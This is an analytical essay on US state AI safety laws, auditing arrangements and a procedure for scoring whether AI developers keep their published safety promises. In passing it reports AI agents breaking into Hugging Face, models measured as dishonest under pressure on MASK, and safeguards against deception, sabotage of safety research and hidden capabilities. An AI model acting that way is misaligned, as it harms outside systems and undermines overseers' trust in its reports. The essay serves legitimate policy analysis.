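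In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The acts leave other legal duties in place, so a false safety claim may also break ordinary laws against deceiving consumers or investors. For a company that sells shares, an investor lawsuit could well be a bigger threat than a $1 million fine.

### Withdrawing a promise instead of breaking it

The state laws penalize a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The developer can still change the framework without advance notice. It must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, but the laws set no standard that the justification must meet.

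A developer whose model would break a commitment in its safety framework can avoid the fine by weakening that commitment first. But amending the framework does not excuse a false statement about a test result. The laws are therefore better at making developers tell the truth about what they did than at making them keep to a plan.

Penalties also give developers a reason to promise less from the start. Suppose a developer promises to run a certain test on every model, but accidents or deadlines prevent it from doing so in 5% of releases, and regulators discover half of these failures. With a $1 million fine, the promise costs the developer an average of $25,000 per release. With a $3.7 billion fine, large enough to deter the lie in the earlier example, the average is about $92 million. The developer would then drop any promise worth less than that in sales or goodwill.

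SB 53 makes this worse in one respect, because its good-faith exception covers false statements but not failures to follow the framework. A developer can therefore break the law by missing a promised test in good faith. Both kinds of violation also carry the same maximum penalty. A better law would fine false statements more heavily than missed precautions and require some tests that a developer can't drop.

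Anthropic's response to SB 53 is the best-known example of this problem. Just before the law took effect, the company met its legal duties by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework that was separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the compliance document significantly thinner because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed promises stayed in the scaling policy, outside the framework that the law requires it to follow. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and Gallagher concludes that if even the most safety-conscious company responds to a binding law by promising little, others will follow. The Midas Project is a critic of these companies, and its article includes Google's replies about Deep Think but no reply from Anthropic about the compliance framework.

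Keeping two documents is defensible. If every goal in the scaling policy could lead to a lawsuit, Anthropic's lawyers would probably want to remove the ambitious ones, and readers would lose information about what the company hopes to do. Williams and Freund note that the risk reports required by the voluntary policy seem broadly consistent with the internal-use summaries that SB 53 requires, so the voluntary policy has some substance.

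SB 53 also applies in part to the scaling policy, because it forbids misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic would probably violate the law if it said it had followed the policy when it knew it had not, but probably not if it departed from the policy and said so. Whether a court can enforce a promise therefore depends on which document the promise is in.

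New York may hold the compliance framework to a stricter standard than California does. California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each topic. The New York office can also write rules to implement the act. If it uses that power well, it could reject a framework that names risks without explaining what the developer will do about them.

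### Who should write the standards?

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has said that SB 53 is arguably better for prescribing so little. According to Gallagher's summary, he thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. Developers' experience supports him. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones kept changing, and OpenAI retired tests on which its models had nearly perfect scores. A law requiring those tests could have kept companies running them after the results were no longer very useful to readers. Even SB 53's definition of a frontier model may become outdated quickly, and the act requires a state department to review it every year.

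But a developer that writes its own standards chooses what it is audited against. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is easy to follow. Such an audit makes a broken promise more likely to be caught, but it gives readers little reason to think the model is safe.

A company's own safety rules can also be unclear, and then somebody has to interpret them. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI first wrote in the safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards against misalignment were meant to apply only if the model could also work independently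 over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous. SB 53 was already in force, so California's attorney general could have asked a court to decide, but no independent body could have settled the question before the launch.

Gallagher prefers the model used in accounting. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit with technical expertise, writes the rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board, so companies don't write the rules that auditors check them against. She also cites a proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under this proposal, the government would define the outcomes it wanted, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop technical methods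 for achieving them.

If developers can choose among competing regulators, the most lenient one might win the most business. The government is supposed to prevent this by withdrawing the licences of regulators that fail. That may work for common harms, which show up quickly, but a regulator that is careless about a rare catastrophe could look successful for years. In accounting, the people who write the rules have more chances to find mistakes, because thousands of companies publish similar accounts every year.

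Ball's objection is stronger against laws that name particular tests or set pass marks than against rules about how to report. A standards body could require developers to register tests before seeing results, publish every result, test the previous model under the same conditions and identify the exact version tested. These rules would stay useful as the tests changed. A new body could start with them and leave the choice of tests to people who work with the models.

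EU regulators may be the first to add audits and legal penalties. CSET suggested in 2025 that the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, as a minimum standard, might indicate what other countries will expect. Developers that sell in Europe have to comply with the AI Act anyway, and may find it easier to follow the same rules everywhere.

### Who pays the auditor, and who can publish

Illinois goes further than California or New York by requiring an independent audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and reporting, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is demanding enough or whether a model is acceptably safe.

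Companies have also voluntarily agreed to outside evaluation. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI promised to do the same, and in November it reached an agreement with four evaluators.

| | Illinois auditor | New York office | OpenAI's outside evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses | the developer | the state | OpenAI, by agreement with each evaluator |
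| Who pays | the developer | large developers, in shares set by the state | depends on the agreement |
| What they see | everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | company filings and confidential summaries of internal risks | unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Who publishes | the developer, with redactions, within 30 days | the office, in a yearly report from 2028 | depends on the agreement |

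*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when the companies they assess pay them or buy other services from them. It cites a proposal by the AI Evaluator Forum for minimum conditions on access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

The Illinois act deals with part of this problem by barring the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and by barring payment that depends on the findings. But it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the following year. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million in profit a year from a developer, and a harsh report creates an even chance of losing the next four years' work. The harsh report would then cost the auditor an average of $4 million in future profit, even though this year's fee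 is safe.

The state could remove that pressure by choosing the auditor and collecting the fee from the developer. New York already charges large developers for the cost of running its law, so it has a way to collect the money. A contract of several years that the developer couldn't cancel after a bad report would also help.

An annual audit may also come too late. If a developer releases a model every two months, the next audit has only a one in six chance of coming out before the next release. Suppose the audit would certainly expose a lie, and outsiders have an independent 50% chance of exposing it in time. The audit then raises d, the total chance of exposure in time, from 50% to 58%. For a release worth five ordinary ones, the fine needed to keep the developer honest falls only from 4.6 to 3.2 times the value of an ordinary release. If an auditor instead checked each report before the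 next release and caught nine lies in ten, d would be 95% and the developer would stay honest without any fine.

Evaluators who work inside the company can check a system card more thoroughly, because they can watch the tests as they happen and compare the results with the draft. But they depend on the company for access, and they may come to share its staff's view of what counts as a serious problem. If they need permission to publish and publish nothing, a reader can't tell whether they found no problems or the company refused permission.

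A developer could solve this by having its evaluators publish a short statement with every release. They would say whether they saw all the tests, whether the system card matched the results, and whether the developer had stopped them from disclosing anything important. They could keep technical details secret and still report a mismatch. Because readers would expect the statement every time, they would notice if it was missing.

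Illinois auditors have wide access but little control over what readers see. The developer can require them to work on its premises, restrict their notes and bind them to confidentiality. The developer publishes a summary and redacts the report, though it must describe and justify what it removes as far as secrecy allows. The state has a right only to the redacted version, although the attorney general could presumably get more in a lawsuit. An independent reviewer could at least confirm that each redaction protects a real secret. METR did something similar when Anthropic showed it the full text of the pilot risk report.

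An auditor that runs its own tests must also decide whether to publish the questions. Dave and colleagues simulated this choice in a market of six AI developers and 51 customer groups over 40 monthly rounds. When the evaluator kept its questions and their weighting secret, scores on most tests came closer to customers' satisfaction with the models, but on a few tests the gap grew. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. The researchers treat the simulation as a source of ideas to check, not as a forecast. For safety audits, a sensible compromise would be for the auditor to publish its method and some sample questions, and keep the rest secret until it replaces the test.

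## Scoring a developer's record of kept and broken promises

Readers without an auditor can still check whether a developer kept its earlier promises. Press coverage alone gives a distorted picture because journalists cover missing safety reports but not those published on time. A fair score starts from a complete list of promises, compiled the same way for every developer.

### A procedure

1. *Save the promise.* Copy its exact wording, date and version number. If one sentence contains several duties, such as testing a model, publishing the results and holding the model back, list them separately.
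2. *List every release the promise covers.* Do this before looking at what the developer published, and include the releases that nobody complained about.
3. *Record what the developer published and when.* Note the launch date too, and any explanation the company gave.
4. *Classify each case.* The table gives a test for each class.

| Class | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Kept | The developer did what it promised by the time the model launched |
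| Late | It did so after the launch |
| Narrowed by interpretation | It relied on a reading that the wording didn't clearly support and that it first published with the release or afterwards |
| Changed beforehand | It replaced the promise before the release |
| Broken | The promise clearly covered the release, and the developer didn't do what it said |

Some cases will stay unresolved because the evidence is private, and the scorer should mark them that way instead of guessing.

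Saving the wording of each promise matters because companies revise it, sometimes quietly. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its safety framework between May 2024 and April 2026. According to the blog post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest was the only one published without a press release. A scorer who judged a model released in February 2026 by the April text would be using the wrong rule.

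### Reports that came late or not at all

Google and OpenAI signed the White House commitments of July 2023. According to Wang and colleagues, the promise to report publicly at first covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". When more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than a company's own best model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes this as an apparent violation of the White House promise and of similar ones that Google made to the G7 and at the Seoul summit. These promises almost certainly covered the model, since Google advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a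 report was "forthcoming", but there was still no report a week later. Google published a model card later that month, so the case counts as late.

Earlier that year, OpenAI had similarly released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nolan and Kahn that such failures were particularly disappointing because the companies had volunteered to publish.

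The White House promise set no deadline, so Google and OpenAI could argue that they kept it. But customers start relying on a model at launch, so a report published afterwards can't help them decide whether to adopt it. Recording the length of the delay in days would be better than marking the report "late", because a two-month delay does much more harm than a two-day one.

GPT-4.1 is harder to score. OpenAI released it in April 2025 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it wouldn't publish one because the model wasn't a frontier model. Critics argued that the model's gains in ability warranted a report regardless of that label. OpenAI was probably right under the White House wording, since it already sold stronger reasoning models, so the release is excluded at the second step of the procedure. OpenAI's own promise from the same month, to publish findings with each frontier model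 release, leaves more room for dispute because OpenAI decides which models count as frontier.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, didn't sign the White House commitments but did sign the ones in Seoul, which include disclosing a model's capabilities and being open about its risk assessments. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report and didn't answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed. It published its first model card in August, which makes Grok 4 late by more than a month.

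### Disputes over what the promise meant

The procedure separates two questions in the dispute over Google's February 2026 upgrade of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The first is whether Google tested the upgraded mode. In the wording Gallagher quotes, Google promised in its framework to run evaluations after "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The upgrade clearly brought such an increase. Google first answered that its earlier evaluations were enough, which would have been a narrow reading of that promise. It later said it had run more. If so, it kept the promise, but nobody outside Google can confirm that it ran them.

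The second question is what readers could see at launch. Google had published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November, but it covered the earlier model. For the upgrade, Google DeepMind published notes on how it had measured the mode's abilities in reasoning, science and programming. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) followed a week later. Gallagher thinks the upgraded mode ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so on her reading the safety information was late.

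The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about which safeguards OpenAI had promised. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special protections for models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these protections, in violation of California's law. OpenAI replied that the protections applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

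OpenAI deserves some credit for caution in its classification, since its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treated the model as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. But a reader couldn't have known about the condition on independent work before the release. OpenAI also had no robust test for the ability to work independently, so under its reading a model might never trigger the protections. I would classify the case as narrowed by interpretation. A scorer who accepted OpenAI's account of what it had always meant would classify it as kept, and should note next to the score that it relies on that account.

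A later dispute remains unresolved. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally seemed to meet the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. The founder of the Midas Project read the framework the same way. OpenAI later named Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, as its first Critical model, so it evidently did not consider the earlier models Critical. Settling the dispute would take someone with access to OpenAI's internal tests and the authority to interpret its framework.

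### xAI's 50% limit

The clearest breach is of a numerical limit in xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, dated 20 August 2025, which made "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" a condition of deployment. MASK is a public test that asks a model a question neutrally, then pressures it to lie and checks whether it contradicts its earlier answer.

Six days later, xAI reported in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that the new model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company thought its safety training might be partly responsible, because that training taught the model to answer any request that didn't show clear harmful intent. It concluded that the result didn't raise serious concerns because it didn't expect people to widely use a coding model as a general assistant. Yet in the same card, xAI wrote that it had run most of the Grok 4 tests on the new model because the model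 could serve as a general-purpose chat model.

Gallagher argues that a dishonest model may be more dangerous as an agent than in conversation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, told The Information that xAI was trying to violate its policy quietly (*XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*). That criticism is only partly fair, because although xAI didn't mention the limit in the card, it did publish the number that let outsiders discover the breach. The procedure scores reporting and deployment separately because xAI reported honestly but broke its promise about deployment.

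xAI had a better defence that it didn't use. Its framework allowed that, for a particular type of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. The example it gave was a model with hacking abilities that only trusted defenders could use, which is some way from a coding model on general sale to businesses. If xAI had invoked this exception, the case would count as narrowed by interpretation. It would also have shown that the limit had never been very firm.

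The table lists the other Grok models with known scores, because one breach is only part of the record. The scores for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 come from The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, and those for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*.

| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Result under the 50% limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 43% | released before the limit existed |
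| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | 71.9% | broken |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | depends on the mode |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | kept |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 0.67% on a regraded test | limit no longer in the framework |

The limit didn't specify whether it applied with reasoning switched on, so Grok 4 Fast either met it or exceeded it by 13 percentage points. Grok 4.1 narrowly met the limit, at 49%. If the test had about a thousand questions, the standard error would be 1.6 points, too large to be confident that the true rate was below 50%.

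xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published at the end of December, repeats the limit and adds no exception for coding models. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, omits the number. xAI now promises to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated two weeks later, describes the dishonesty rate as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

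Grok 4.5 scored 0.67%, a very large drop, but xAI had also changed the grading so that obvious role-playing no longer counted as lying. The new test may be better, but without an older model's score on it, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the model and how much from the grading. For Grok 4.5, the original promise belongs in the "changed beforehand" class, regardless of the new score.

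The limit was a weak safeguard even when xAI kept to it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. A record of kept promises can show that a developer does what it says, but a reader still has to judge whether the promises are any good.

| Release | Promise at issue | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
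| Gemini 2.5 Pro | publish a report | late |
| Deep Research | publish a report | late |
| GPT-4.1 | publish a report | probably not covered |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | evaluate after a large gain | unresolved, since only Google can confirm the tests |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | add safeguards at the High level | narrowed by interpretation |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | stay below 50% dishonesty | broken |

These disputes were chosen from those critics had already found, so they are not a sound basis for calculating how often a company keeps its word. They also leave out promises that companies kept to their own disadvantage. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra, which its framework required, belongs in its record as much as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex does.

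### How much a kept promise should count

A kept promise is evidence of commitment only if a less committed developer would probably have broken it. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader sees a 50% chance that a developer is committed and a 50% chance that it is an opportunist, which keeps promises only when that suits it.

| Promise | Committed developer keeps it | Opportunist keeps it | Belief in commitment after one kept | After one broken |
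| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Costly | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

The reader updates by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the two developers' rates. Each kept easy promise multiplies the odds by 95/90, or about 1.06. Ten of them multiply the odds by 1.72, which moves the reader's belief from 50% to only 63%. One kept hard promise multiplies the odds by 90/20, or 4.5, which moves the belief from 50% to 82%, about as far as 28 kept easy promises would.

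Breaking an easy promise is more informative than keeping one, because it halves the odds. If a developer kept ten easy promises and broke an eleventh, the reader's estimate would be 46%, slightly below where it started. This is a reason to take late model cards seriously, even though publishing a model card is routine.

The calculation for ten promises assumes that each was a separate decision. If a developer has a department that produces a system card for every model, ten cards may reflect a single decision to set up that department. In the extreme case, the ten cards count as one kept promise, and belief rises only to 51%.

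How much a developer gives up by keeping a promise also depends on the circumstances. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, when even an opportunist would have had reason to look careful. If that raised an opportunist's chance of keeping the promise from 20% to 60%, the reader's belief should rise to 60% instead of 82%. A promise to halt at a dangerous capability provides no evidence until a model reaches that capability.

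Scorers make mistakes too. If they classified one kept promise in ten as broken, but never a broken promise as kept, a committed developer would appear to break a costly promise 19% of the time and an opportunist 82%. After an apparent breach, the reader's belief that the developer is committed should then fall to 19%, not the 11% that would follow from error-free scoring. The correction should be larger for a case as contested as GPT-5.3-Codex.

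### Two published scorings

Wang and colleagues' 2025 study of the White House commitments is the closest existing work to the procedure above. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is broader. It covers how responsibly companies develop AI, and broken promises are only part of that.

| | White House study | AI Safety Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it scores | 8 commitments, as 30 indicators | 37 indicators in six areas of safety |
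| Companies | 16 signatories | 9 developers in the US, China and Europe |
| Evidence | companies' own publications to the end of 2024 | public sources and a company survey, to 3 June 2026 |
| Scorers | two of the researchers, then all four where the two disagreed | seven outside experts |
| Scale | yes or no, added up | letter grades, with no fixed weights within an area |
| Highest and lowest | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% | Anthropic C+, Mistral F |

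The White House study's main strength is that others can check it. The researchers took each indicator from the text of the commitments and published a reason and a source for each of the 480 scores. Two of them scored every case independently and agreed on 363, or 76%. They attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording, so careful readers of the same documents would probably differ on many promises.

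Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero on that commitment. The paper gives the average for it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% is possible, because no company scored above two thirds, and even if the other five had all scored two thirds, the average would be only 21%.

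The study can't show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies made them. Its evidence also ends before any of the releases discussed here, so OpenAI's 83% doesn't reflect Deep Research or GPT-5.3-Codex.

The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and uses more kinds of evidence, including press reports. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Reviewers each covered the areas they knew best and graded companies against absolute standards. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

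Small differences between letter grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, the grade it had received the previous winter, while Google DeepMind's 2.01 was barely enough for a C. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one severe reviewer changed a company's letter grade.

Some of the indicators measure cooperation or opinion more than conduct. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. xAI fell from a D to an F in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey, but because the indicators have no fixed weights, readers can't calculate how much that contributed. The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel later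 argued that OpenAI had passed its Critical threshold, though this doesn't make her grades wrong.

The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A developer that lied convincingly about problems in its system cards would therefore get a better grade than one that admitted them.

Of the four companies in both scorings, Google ranks third and Meta last each time, while OpenAI and Anthropic swap the top two places. The scores differ much more than the rankings. OpenAI earned 83% for taking identifiable steps towards its promises, but a C from experts who asked whether its safety practices were good enough. These results are compatible because a company can keep modest promises and still be poorly prepared for a dangerous model.

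### Three ways a score can mislead

Vague promises are easy to keep, and Wang and colleagues deliberately gave credit for any constructive step when a commitment was too broad to define. Meta therefore earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no audio or image models also received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which were worth 4 of the 30 points, as many as Apple earned in total.

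Scoring by the percentage of promises kept would also have rewarded xAI for replacing its 50% limit with a promise to act on its own judgement, which is almost impossible to break. If no evidence could show that a promise was broken, the scorer should mark it as untestable and leave it out of the percentage.

Developers that promise more have more chances to fail, so scoring them only on the share of promises they keep can favor those that promise less. Suppose there are ten useful safety measures. One developer promises two and carries out both, while another promises all ten and carries out eight. The first has kept 100% of its promises and the second 80%, but the second has taken four times as many precautions. Publishing two numbers, one for how much the developer promised and one for how much of that it did, avoids this problem.

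The institute's absolute standards also keep companies from benefiting by making no promises. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic for withdrawing its pause pledge but still ranked it above companies that had never made one. DeepSeek and Mistral, which have published no safety framework, gained no advantage from lacking one.

Missing public evidence is a breach only if the developer promised to publish it. Suppose 100 companies promise to protect their model weights, 60 do so properly, and half of those 60 describe how. The 40 with poor protection have nothing to describe, so 70 companies are silent, and 30 of them kept their promise. A scorer who counted every silence as a failure would be wrong about 43% of the silent companies.
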